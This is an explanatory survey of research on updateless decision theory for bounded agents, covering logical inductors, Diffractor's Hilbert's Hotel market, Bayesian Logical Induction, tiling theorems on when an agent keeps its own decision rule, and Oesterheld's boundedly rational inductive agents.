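An inductor that has run for only a short time doesn't know the digit yet. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses such an inductor to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on what the inductor learns when it runs for longer. With Garrabrant's hidden bit, for example, the policy could be to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. The post concedes that this doesn't promise the kind of insight one would want from a real solution. Someone also has to decide how long the short run should be, because the prices are arbitrary if it is too short and the inductor already knows the digit if it is too long.

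### Beliefs that answer questions

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts about adapting updateless choice to agents with limited computing power, lets the thinking time depend on the question. The early beliefs are a program instead of a list. A later self can give the program any sentence, and the program returns the probability the early self would have reached after a little thought.

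The thinking time grows only in proportion to the length of the question. Suppose the early self gets one second for each zero in the position of the digit, which gives it 12 seconds for the trillionth digit and 15 for the quadrillionth. It can't compute either digit in that time, so it considers odd and even equally likely. It therefore values a policy of paying at $45, and the later self pays. The third digit takes hardly any time to work out, so the early self knows that it is even, and the later self keeps its money.

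The early self could hardly use less time, since just reading a question takes time proportional to its length. Diffractor compares the arrangement to a vastly more capable later self asking your present self for a decision. If you need a day to understand the situation, a week to decide seems fair, while ten seconds would be too short and a hundred years would defeat the purpose.

The time limit can also help the agent cooperate. A small program may cooperate with a powerful agent only if it can verify that the agent will decide by quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent instead simulates the small program in full and finds that it will defect, the agent defects too, and both lose. They could have cooperated if the agent had deferred to its early, simple beliefs.

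Oddly, the agent's decision depends on how the offer is worded. If the predictor describes the billionth digit as the "1 + 1 + 1 + …th", the description takes so long to finish that the early self has time to compute the digit, and the agent refuses to pay. Diffractor considers this an advantage, because writing a problem inefficiently gives the agent more time to work on it. But a predictor who wants the $10 should therefore describe the digit as briefly as possible.

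### A hotel with infinitely many floors

In a market that answers an agent's questions, traders must be able to bet on any sentence the agent might ask about. A trader therefore has to be a program that takes a sentence and a day and returns an order. This breaks the original algorithm in two places. The original market maker finds all of a day's prices together, which is possible because the orders cover only finitely many sentences. With orders for every sentence, each of which can depend on every price, it would have to solve for infinitely many prices at once, which no program can do in general. The budgeter also has to check that a trader can afford its bets, and it can't add up infinitely many of them.

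Diffractor solves both problems by arranging the sentences in Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors. A sentence with n symbols has a room on floor n, so each floor holds finitely many sentences. A trader that bets on floor n may use only current and past prices from that floor and the floors below.

To find a price on floor 3 on day 2, the market maker now needs only the prices on floors 1, 2 and 3 for days 1 and 2. It can solve these six problems one after another, and each involves finitely many prices.

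Traders carry their money up the hotel with them. A trader that arrives on floor 7 with $5 and picks up $1 it left there yesterday has $6 to bet with on that floor. If it spends $2, it might leave $1 for tomorrow and take the other $3 up to floor 8. The budgeter can check each floor separately, because nothing the trader does higher up can make it overspend on floor 7. When the deductive process proves a sentence, a bank works out how many shares of it the trader bought and pays the trader on the ground floor the next day. A trader can therefore bring money down from a high floor by buying shares in a long but obviously true sentence there and waiting for its proof.

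Sorting by length is only one possibility. Diffractor calls the general pattern a *dependency structure*. It sorts all pairs of a sentence and a day into batches and specifies which batches' prices a trader may use when betting on a given batch. It has to meet five conditions:

- every batch has only finitely many batches below it;
- every batch has another batch above it, so money never gets stuck;
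- every batch contains at least one pair and only finitely many;
- no batch depends on prices from a later day;
- every day has a lowest batch, where the bank can pay traders.

In the hotel, a sentence of length k on day m belongs to batch (k, m), and one batch is below another if neither of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller. The limits on the size of each batch and on the number of batches below it matter most, because with them, answering each question requires solving finitely many finite problems instead of one infinite problem. Diffractor argues informally that any such structure yields a logical inductor with early beliefs about arbitrarily late sentences.

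### What the hotel can't provide

The ban on looking at higher floors also blocks some useful bets. In an ordinary inductor, the expected net change in prices is zero, because traders would profit from a predictable rise. Suppose the agent puts its expected utility at 0.50 today, but market prices imply that next month's estimate will average 0.60. A trader should buy at today's price. But the claim about next month's estimate is longer and therefore on a higher floor, so the trader can't use its price to bet on today's estimate.

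Merging the lowest floors lets traders compare all the prices on them, but only for sentences up to some fixed length. Beyond that length, the agent may expect a situation to go badly, then realize when asked about it in detail that it will probably go well, and still be unable to correct the original estimate. Diffractor had argued that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow a particular decision rule, but the argument used a Dutch book that requires comparing prices across separate floors, which traders can't do. Diffractor had not found a way to repair it.

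A second problem is that an inductor doesn't bound an early self's estimates of how much influence later choices have. Diffractor's agent defers to an earlier self to the extent that the earlier self thinks the present choice affects its own expected gain. These estimates have to be bounded, because an early self that attaches great importance to every later situation can lock the agent into terrible decisions. But if nobody else is betting much on a sentence, a trader can push its price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent. The trader can therefore make a vast number of situations look important while risking very little money.

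Diffractor suggests estimating influence by auction instead. To claim that a situation matters, a trader would have to put down money and wait until the next day for a refund. If a claim cost $1, a trader with $100 could make at most 100 claims a day. Diffractor had not worked out how to build such an auction into the inductor.

Prices on very high floors are unreliable whatever the traders do. A trader that keeps carrying all its money upwards without spending it never gets it back. To avoid this loss, it has to leave some on the floors it passes. If it starts with $16 and leaves half of what it has on each floor, it has less than 2 cents after ten floors. A more patient trader can save its money for the floors above, where it can outspend the first trader and set bad prices. Any trader that avoids the loss can be outspent in the same way on some high enough floor.

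A trader that corrects the prices of very long sentences can recover its money by buying an obvious truth of that length, but it then has to wait for the deductive process to prove it. If the sentences are extremely long, the trader spends most days waiting and can enforce sensible prices only on rare days. Diffractor is almost certain that, for any number c, an inductor can eventually price sentences of up to c·n symbols well on day n, and thinks that any polynomial in n is possible too. Diffractor was recalling earlier work and did not publish a proof. The inductor's early beliefs about sentences much longer than these limits will be useless.

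An agent therefore can't consult its earliest self about everything. In cases like the mugging, Diffractor's rule is to consult the most recent self that could still have committed to a plan and did not yet know the outcome. An agent that computed the digit on day 4,000 would use its beliefs from just before then. A later self would already know that the digit is even and see no reason to pay. A much earlier self would prefer to wait until it knew more before deciding. The agent also can't consult the self it would have been if the digit had been odd, because there may be no fact about what that self would have believed.

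Postponing a decision usually helps because the agent can learn more before choosing. Suppose two actions each look worth 0.5 today, but further thought will show that one is worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. Choosing today is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.9. Waiting can be a mistake if the agent faces an opponent who can see a commitment made today but can't predict a choice made later.

Diffractor began the series in March 2024 and promised to give the full algorithm in the eighth of ten parts. In December 2025 the series page listed only five parts, ending with the one about the hotel. Diffractor had written that inductors of this kind were not quite enough to make the algorithm work.

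### Treating a price list as an observation

Demski and colleagues describe Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, which he has not published himself. It supplies missing beliefs using a rule rather than traders' bets, and is meant to determine what an updateless agent can count as an observation. An agent that learns by thinking may change its beliefs without seeing anything new, so Demski and colleagues use the agent's full list of prices in place of an observation. A policy then assigns an action to every price list the agent might reach.

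To choose such a policy, the agent needs probabilities for its future price lists. But a sentence that states a whole price list is far longer than any sentence on the list, because it has to include every listed sentence and its price. The agent therefore has no market price for the sentences that describe what it might observe.

Demski and colleagues call a sentence *small* on a given day if the market gives it a real price and *large* if not. They draw the line far enough out that efficient traders can't exploit the prices of large sentences, whatever those prices are. Eisenstat uses this freedom to make the large sentences fit a Bayesian pattern. He starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day. He rounds the prices, so that only finitely many lists are possible for each day, and keeps the rounded prices of the small sentences.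 The probabilities of large sentences have to follow three rules, where L[φ] is the price that list L gives to φ:

- given that the price list on some later day is L, the probability of φ is L[φ];
- given the lists for several later days, the latest one determines the probability;
- today's probability of φ is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, so Pₙ(φ) = Σ Pₙ(tomorrow's list is L) · L[φ], where the sum runs over all possible lists L.

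Suppose that only two lists, A and B, are possible tomorrow:

| Sentence | Price today | Price on list A | Price on list B |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ψ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The agent has to give list A a probability of ⅓ and list B ⅔. The average is then ⅓ × 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.50 = 0.60 for φ and ⅓ × 0.70 + ⅔ × 0.40 = 0.50 for ψ. If the market produces list A tomorrow, the agent conditions on this, and its probability for φ rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Traders still set the new price, but the change is now also a Bayesian update on a sentence to which the agent had already assigned a probability.

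In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski replies to the Bayesian that one can describe any change of belief as conditioning by inventing the evidence afterwards. Eisenstat's rules avoid this objection in principle, because the agent must assign probabilities to its possible price lists in advance and make them balance today's prices.

An agent can satisfy all of these rules and still evade the requirement by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The averages then balance automatically, but whenever a price changes, the agent has to update on something it considered impossible. Its market prices, meanwhile, reflect that prices do change, since a logical inductor learns this about itself. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete because the beliefs about large sentences can still conflict with the beliefs about small ones. They also suggest a version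 without rounding, which replaces the sum with an integral over lists close to a given one.

### Coin tosses before the offer

Assigning probabilities to future price lists doesn't by itself improve bad early prices. Demski and colleagues hope that an updateless agent can limit the harm from these prices by planning to rely on what it learns later, except where doing so would leave it worse off. They illustrate this with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the agent sees some evidence first.

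The predictor uses a biased coin, and the agent initially considers every possible bias equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin n times as a demonstration and then once more for the actual game. This time it asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and gives $100 if it lands tails, provided the agent would have paid on heads. After k heads in the demonstration, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten heads in ten tosses.

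Suppose the coin lands tails, and the predictor asks what the agent would have done on heads *after the same demonstration*. If h is the probability of heads given the demonstration, a plan to pay is worth

(1 − h) · $100 − h · $10 = $100 − $110h,

which is positive only if h is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and paying is worth $1, so the agent should pay. After ten in a row, paying is worth about −$0.83, so it should refuse.

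The predictor could instead average over every demonstration the agent might have seen. When the coin lands tails, it then gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. In the earlier example, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/11, so planning to pay after such a run raises the agent's overall chance of paying by 1/11. The final toss lands tails half the time on average, so the expected gain is ½ × 1/11 × $100, or about $4.55. The agent has to pay the $10 only if an eleventh head follows. The chance of eleven heads in a row is 1/12, so the expected cost is about $0.83. Planning to pay is clearly better, and a similar calculation favours paying after any other demonstration, so the agent should ignore what it has seen and always pay.

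The agent chooses its policy from the same original beliefs in both cases. It uses the demonstration when the predictor holds it fixed, and ignores it when the predictor averages over it. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations the same way. If a predictor would hold the results of a calculation fixed, the agent should act on those results, however bad its earlier guess was.

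They also describe when this should happen in general. Let φ be the statement that the agent takes a particular action after observing o₁. The expected utility of φ is a sum over all possible observations:

E(U | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(U | φ, o).

Suppose φ has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on the agent's expected utility after every observation other than o₁. Then only the term for o₁ depends on the action, so an updateless agent will choose whatever is best given o₁, just as an agent that had updated would.

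But the agent must judge these effects using its early beliefs. If a bad early price makes it look as if the action after o₁ strongly affects some other case, the agent may give up a real gain for an imaginary one. Diffractor's inductor has the same problem of exaggerated influence. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to make an agent with a logical inductor reason this way, partly because it isn't obvious what should count as an observation.

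### Extending short beliefs to long sentences

Suppose the agent treats its price lists as observations. To choose an action for list L, it has to work out what would follow from "the agent pays when its price list is L", which is a large sentence because it contains L. Eisenstat's rules relate the probabilities of price lists to the prices on them, but they don't specify what would happen if the agent took a given action on a given list.

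In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski worked on additional conditions for updateless choice with a logical inductor. Soto proposed one called *universal instantiation*, under which the agent should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is a long sentence. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the claim "whatever its price list, an agent that pays on that list gets $100 if the digit is odd". It must then give at least 0.9 to the same claim about the particular list L, although no trader has bet on a sentence that long. This lets the agent apply its general beliefs to situations it has never considered.

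Demski and colleagues also propose that expected values should add up. If the agent expects 0.3 from one source of utility and 0.4 from another, it should expect 0.7 from the two together. Ordinary probabilities guarantee this, but the prices of large sentences don't unless it is added as a requirement.

They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make updateless choice work with a logical inductor, at least for an agent that chooses one action at a time instead of a whole policy. They also conjecture that such an agent could be shown not to want to change how it decides. Neither conjecture has been proved. Soto and Demski's earlier conditions let them define a form of updateless choice, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a theorem of this kind.

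The prices in Bayesian Logical Induction still form a logical inductor if the rounding becomes finer quickly enough, because they then closely match the original inductor's prices on every small sentence. The agent that expects no change in its prices satisfies the rules, so the rules don't contradict each other. But Demski and colleagues only sketch the construction and leave out the details of the rounding.

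Soto has since argued that updateless agents face a trade-off that no choice of early beliefs removes. In the discussion of his post *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems*, he points out that an agent whose actions depend on more information can respond better in some situations but is open to exploitation in others. The agent has to use its early beliefs to decide which information is safe to use. Agents with different early beliefs may decide differently and commit to clashing plans, as the two drivers heading for each other did.

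A reader of the post preferred to be updateless only about observations and always update on calculations. They accepted the resulting losses in muggings that use a digit of π, because such offers are probably rare and an agent that expected one could build another agent to pay on its behalf. Soto replied that there may be no sharp line between calculations and observations, and that other agents might not give up the advantages of committing before they calculate. The agent would also have to decide whether to build its substitute before it had thought much, so it might make a bad commitment.

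Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* still leaves open which mathematical truths an updateless agent's early beliefs should include. It counts the need for such beliefs as a disadvantage, since causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. It mentions the option of making the early beliefs part of the agent's current state, alongside its current beliefs, so that the agent could revise them as it learns. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research training programme MATS, Demski has since given less priority to combining updateless choice with learning. He now studies when one logical inductor should trust another, for agents that update on what they learn.

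## Whether the agent would keep its own way of deciding

An agent that can rewrite its own program might replace its decision procedure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study when an agent would not want to do this. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

To make this exact, they treat each decision as belonging to a separate "agent-moment". An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not change how the later one chooses. Trust therefore depends on which changes are available. For example, an agent might turn down every chance to set a single future action in advance but still agree to replace its whole program.

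### A rule that recommends another rule

Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that Newcomb's predictor will examine it on Tuesday, fill the boxes accordingly, and let it choose on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take only the closed box would cause the predictor to expect that choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent, using causal decision theory, expects $990,000 from the rewrite and $11,000 from doing nothing. But on Wednesday, the same theory recommends taking both boxes.

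Demski and colleagues consider a theory that recommends switching to another theory to be in some sense inconsistent. Between Monday and Wednesday, the agent's goals stay the same and it learns nothing new about how the predictor works, yet on Monday it would pay to prevent a choice that its own rule will recommend on Wednesday. Its problem resembles that of the agent that priced both "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 0.60, whose loss also came from its reasoning rather than a lack of information.

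Evidential decision theory passes this test but fails in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that follows it would want to commit in advance to paying. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, says that tiling rules out most existing decision theories.

Some philosophers see no inconsistency here because they think updateless decision theory is about which policy is best, while the other theories are about which action is best for someone already in the situation. *Coherent Care* replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with shared purposes, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. This reply is persuasive if the agent wants only money on both Monday and Wednesday, but less so if its earlier and later selves want different things.

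An agent can also have a reason to change its decision rule that doesn't show the rule is faulty. If an eccentric offers $1 million to anyone who gives up their decision theory, agents using almost any theory will choose to replace it. A tiling theorem therefore has to assume that the world is fair, meaning that success depends on what agents do and not on how they think. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++. By this standard, the troll in Troll Bridge is unfair because it punishes the agent for its reason for crossing.

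### The red and green buttons

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In his first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time. For each observation, it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs. In 2010, Dai replaced this version with UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once.

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

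A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent has to guess what it does on the other occasion. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on that occasion, pressing green now is worth $10q and pressing red is worth $5(1 − q), so it presses green only if q is above ⅓. With q = 0.2 on both occasions, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so it presses red twice and gets $5.

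The problem disappears if the agent cannot tell the two occasions apart, because one choice determines both presses. When it can tell them apart, it has a reason to rewrite itself, because pressing green and fixing its second press to green would be worth $10, compared with $4 for its best ordinary action.

### Why choosing a whole policy tiles

Some actions modify the agent by fixing what it will do in other situations. Demski and colleagues assume that every such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits. They then define a policy's *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour by replacing each self-modification with its imitation and directly prescribing the actions that the modification would have forced.

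The *policy fairness* assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none and has the same expected utility, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every ordinary one. The theorem does not rule out that the agent modifies itself when a self-modifying policy ties with the best ordinary one.

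Policy fairness also excludes gains from thinking less. An agent that hard-wires tomorrow's choice behaves as it would have anyway but avoids the computation needed to work it out again. Savage worried about this kind of effort, and an agent with limited computing power has good reason to care about it.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a different reason. A single calculation settles the whole policy, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. A powerful agent also couldn't choose this way in practice, because even two actions and 30 possible observations give 2^30 policies, more than a billion. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation, and its earlier self has to trust that thinking without knowing what it will conclude.

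### Trusting a choice one has not made yet

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, so it is a better test of trust. The simplest theorem about it assumes *policy coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each action in that policy looks at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. This rules out cases like the two buttons, where pressing green twice is the better policy but each press of green looks worse. Policy fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one, so in every situation some ordinary action looks at least as good as any rewrite the agent would choose.

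The trouble is that this agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its choices are good. Demski and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, in which the agent reasons about how it will choose. Suppose it acts on Monday and again on Tuesday. Let M and T be its actions on the two days, and let r be a Monday action that rewrites the agent so that it will do f on Tuesday. The imitation of r is r̂. The theorem needs five assumptions:

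- *Limited self-modification*: a rewrite fixes one action in one other situation, and the action it fixes is not another rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then doing f anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: "argmax" is the mathematical term for the option at which a quantity is greatest. Among all pairs of an ordinary Monday action and a Tuesday action, one pair has the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent assumes only that it will do "Tuesday's half of the best pair", without being told which action that is. Its best Monday action must then look at least as good as the best pair.
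- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also Tuesday's half of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.

The proof compares the rewrite with the best ordinary Monday action. Here a stands for any ordinary Monday action and b for any Tuesday action, and "max" means the highest value that any choice of them gives:

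1. The rewrite is worth E(U | M = r).
2. By fine-grained fairness, this equals E(U | M = r̂, T = f).
3. This is at most max E(U | M = a, T = f), because r̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
4. This is at most max E(U | M = a, T = b), the value of the best pair, because f is one of the Tuesday actions.
5. By faith in joint argmax, this is at most max E(U | M = a, T = Tuesday's half of the best pair).
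6. By action coordination, this equals max E(U | M = a, T = whatever looks best on Tuesday).
7. By knowledge of the decision procedure, this equals max E(U | M = a), because the agent was already certain that it would do whatever looks best on Tuesday.

So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent needs to know only how it will decide on Tuesday, not what it will do.

### The value of an unknown best move

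Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding of these assumptions. Suppose the agent buys boots or a bicycle on Monday and takes the hill path or the road on Tuesday, with the following expected utilities:

| | Path | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bicycle | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An agent that has compared all four numbers knows that the best pair is boots and the path, worth 0.9, so it loses nothing by leaving Tuesday's choice open. But suppose the agent hasn't finished comparing them and assigns a probability of only 0.8 to the path being Tuesday's choice in the best pair. If learning which choice is in the best pair would not otherwise change its estimates, buying boots and leaving Tuesday open is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Buying boots and forcing itself to take the path is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers the rewrite.

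Comparing four numbers is trivial, but a real agent might face an enormous number of situations. The assumption requires it to value its future best choice as accurately as if it had already made every comparison, which is close to logical omniscience. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that the assumption almost violates their requirement that an agent be able to trust choices it cannot predict.

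The assumption only rules out an agent that undervalues its later choice. An agent that overrates its own judgement also satisfies it, and will also see no reason to change. The theorem therefore shows when an agent is content with its way of deciding, but it doesn't show that the agent ought to be.

Reflective oracles could give an agent the required knowledge, but no program can compute one. *Seeking Collaborators* also points out that an agent can easily trust another agent if it can foresee everything that agent will do, so oracles would not show how to trust a choice that the agent can't predict.

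The proof also places expectations inside other expectations, so the agent must have beliefs about its own beliefs. Paul Christiano and others developed an earlier framework for this, although no program could feasibly run it. But because the argument uses probabilities rather than proofs, Löb's theorem is not the obstacle it was for agents that act only on what they can prove.

### How far an inductor gets

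A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own later probabilities, and in the long run its expectations match its later ones on average. If Tuesdays like this one recur, it should stop expecting 0.80 from a choice that it regularly values at 0.90 after choosing. Its introspection is imprecise when two actions are nearly tied, but this is mostly harmless here, because an agent that cannot tell whether it will pick an action worth 0.7000 or one worth 0.7001 can lose at most 0.0001 by picking the worse one.

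The harder requirement is that the inductor give reliable estimates for actions the agent never tries, as well as for its usual ones. The best pair in line 4 of the proof is chosen from all pairs, including many that the agent never tries. Conditional contracts on those pairs lapse, so the exploitation criterion does not force their prices to be right. The inductor would also need early beliefs good enough for updateless choice, which Bayesian Logical Induction was meant to help with.

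*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents that choose with an inductor. It assumes that utility is a known function of the agent's whole sequence of actions. The agent eventually expects that handing its next few choices to another efficient program would bring no gain relative to what its next choice can affect. The number of choices handed over has to stay fixed, and the other program cannot base its actions on the inductor's prices.

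Eisenstat's result relies on an assumption similar to faith in joint argmax. The agent's expected utility for "whatever I do" must approach its expected utility for the particular action it will take, even after a few actions it would not normally have chosen. The assumption fails when the toll collector runs the driver's program, because the driver expects a higher toll on whichever road it takes than on either road considered separately.

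A fixed number of steps is also a serious limit. An agent that is 99.9% sure of choosing well at each step, independently of the others, would give itself only about a 37% chance of choosing well a thousand times in a row. It may turn down a long plan that would succeed if it kept going.

### Replacing faith with a record

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated working draft, tries to replace faith in joint argmax with something an agent can learn. It cites a manuscript dated 16 September 2025, so it was written after that. The draft is on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, and is not a published paper. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, because Ed's listed projects include *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), which Kapelko wrote alone.

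The note first lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, so this error does not grow. If ε is 0.1, as in the example with the boots, no rewrite can look more than 0.1 better than the best ordinary action.

The error shrinks only if the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly. The note uses a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), a design by Oesterheld and colleagues that tests efficient recommendations and follows those with a good record. Its regret in a round is the value of the best pair minus the value of the pair it chose. According to the note's argument, the average regret approaches zero. If the best pairs are worth at least 0.05 more than every other pair, an average regret of 0.001 means the agent chose a worse pair in at most 2% of rounds.

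Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure also assumed certainty, so dropping that assumption introduces errors in them too. Suppose two descriptions of the agent's action agree unless it has misjudged which action is best. If the agent assigns probability 0.01 to a misjudgement under one description and 0.02 under the other, and utilities range from 0 to 1, its expected utilities under the two descriptions can differ by at most 0.03. Fairness adds another error, because the agent's estimates for a rewrite and its imitation may differ even when their true values are equal.

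All these errors vanish on average if the inductor meets two conditions. First, its conditional prices for the relevant events must match how often those events happen, on every infinite set of rounds that a program can pick out within the time allowed. Second, the rewards from each pair must average to that pair's true value on every such set. Both conditions apply only to the rewards, the record of which pairs the agent chose, and comparisons between actions, so the inductor can be wrong about the rest of mathematics.

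According to the note, a trader can exploit an inductor that breaks the condition on prices by repeatedly betting against its bias. The trader stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth each time, so the argument assumes that each bet pays out before the next one is placed. The condition on rewards depends on the world as well as on the inductor. If the same pair brings high rewards in some years and low rewards in others, no way of setting prices can make that condition hold.

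### What exploration adds

Even with accurate estimates, the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. The note gives an example with two Monday actions and two Tuesday actions:

| | First Tuesday action | Second Tuesday action |
|---|---|---|
| Monday action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Monday action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whatever the agent does on Tuesday. But if choosing A is a sure sign that it will take the second Tuesday action, and choosing B is a sure sign that it will take the first, A looks worth 0.2 and B 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. To exclude such cases, the note first assumes that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in another.

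It offers two ways to drop this assumption. One is to consider only cases in which the agent's usual Monday action is best whatever the Tuesday action is. The agent can check this using its own estimates, but these cases may not include the best overall policy.

The other way is for the agent to commit itself to exploring. It has to try every pair infinitely often, while the share of days it spends exploring falls to zero. For example, it could explore on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 days and 1,000 of the first million. The agent then measures the value of every pair directly instead of inferring it from what one choice suggests about another, and its average result approaches the value of the best pair. By fairness, a rewrite is worth the same as some pair, so it can't beat the best one. The agent never has to carry out a rewrite to learn this, because it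 can try the imitation together with the action the rewrite would have forced.

Exploration has the opposite effect in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, because the argument there relies on the agent always taking the action it considers best. When the agent explores, it may take a different action. The newer note avoids the problem by allowing errors and making exploration so rare that it hardly affects the average.

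Committing to explore has the drawbacks described earlier. The note also assumes that each pair has a constant average reward. This assumption excludes the predictor that could not predict exploration, because with that predictor, taking the 10 earned a higher reward when it was unexpected than when the agent did it regularly.

It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the commitment. On an exploration day it may have to take an action that it considers worse, and it might prefer to rewrite itself to skip the experiment. The theorem allows this because such days carry almost no weight in the average. Removing the commitment entirely would change infinitely many future actions, which limited self-modification does not permit.

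An average advantage that shrinks toward zero is a weak guarantee against a change that only has to happen once. Suppose a rewrite looked better by 0.4 on each of those 100 exploration days and never on any other day. Its average advantage over 10,000 days would be only 0.004, but an agent that could replace its whole program would need only one of those 100 days to do it. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't fully learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

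The note removes less of the omniscience assumption than its title suggests. Its agent chooses from the same finite table in every round, and the proofs assume that a program can decide the relevant comparisons between true values in the time allowed. In this setting, an agent can learn from its record how good its usual choice is. A chess player in a position nobody has played before has no such record, and this was the case that made faith in joint argmax so demanding.

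Every tiling theorem in *Understanding Trust* also treats self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works as intended. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (Demski, 2026), a successor paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor. Its proof that the agent would keep its way of deciding uses a single set of prices to compare the rewrite with the alternative. A successor with its own inductor would have a second set of prices, and the earlier agent would have to decide how far to rely on them. The note suggests that the earlier agent could tell its successor which comparisons matter and how accurate they must be, without trying to predict the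 successor's actions. Demski's current project at MATS poses a version of this question in which one inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI.

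## Judging choices instead of probabilities

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, described earlier, an agent chooses between a sure ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. The offer leads to a contradiction if the agent knows every logical fact and always takes the more valuable option.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by dropping the assumption that the agent knows what each option is worth. They judge the agent over a long run of decisions, without requiring it to give probabilities. To meet their standard, it must have tried the efficient advice available to it and have good evidence against any advice it rejects. An agent that does this is called a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

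The offer is a simpler version of one that *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses against causal decision theory. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box he buys is therefore full only a quarter of the time, and he loses $0.25 on average. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. He can buy only one box, so he knows the seller filled at least one, and he must give some box at least an even chance of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, he accepts, because he expects to lose $0.25 in the sale. He then loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and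 lost nothing.

### Promises, tests and records

Each day t, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assume there is any fact about what reward the other options would have given. The agent tries to maximize only that day's reward. It also states an estimate eₜ of that reward when it chooses.

A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares hypotheses to people advising a novice at chess. One adviser might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6 points on average. The agent can consider any set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time.

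The BRIA criterion has two parts. The first is *no overestimation*, which requires that the average

[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

be at most 0 in the limit as T grows. This is a weak requirement on its own, because an agent could take the worst option every day and estimate 0.

The second part, *coverage*, concerns how the agent treats each hypothesis. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of days on which the agent did what it recommended. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over those days, of the reward minus the promise. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 and brings 0.4 loses 0.5 from its record. The agent covers a hypothesis if either

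- it rejects the hypothesis on only finitely many days, or
- the hypothesis's record, read on the days when the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity.

An agent is a BRIA for a set of hypotheses if it does not overestimate and it covers every hypothesis in the set. To cover a hypothesis, the agent must raise its estimates to match any promises that hold up. Because it can't overestimate, it must also get rewards that match those estimates. The agent doesn't have to test a hypothesis that never promises more than the agent already expects.

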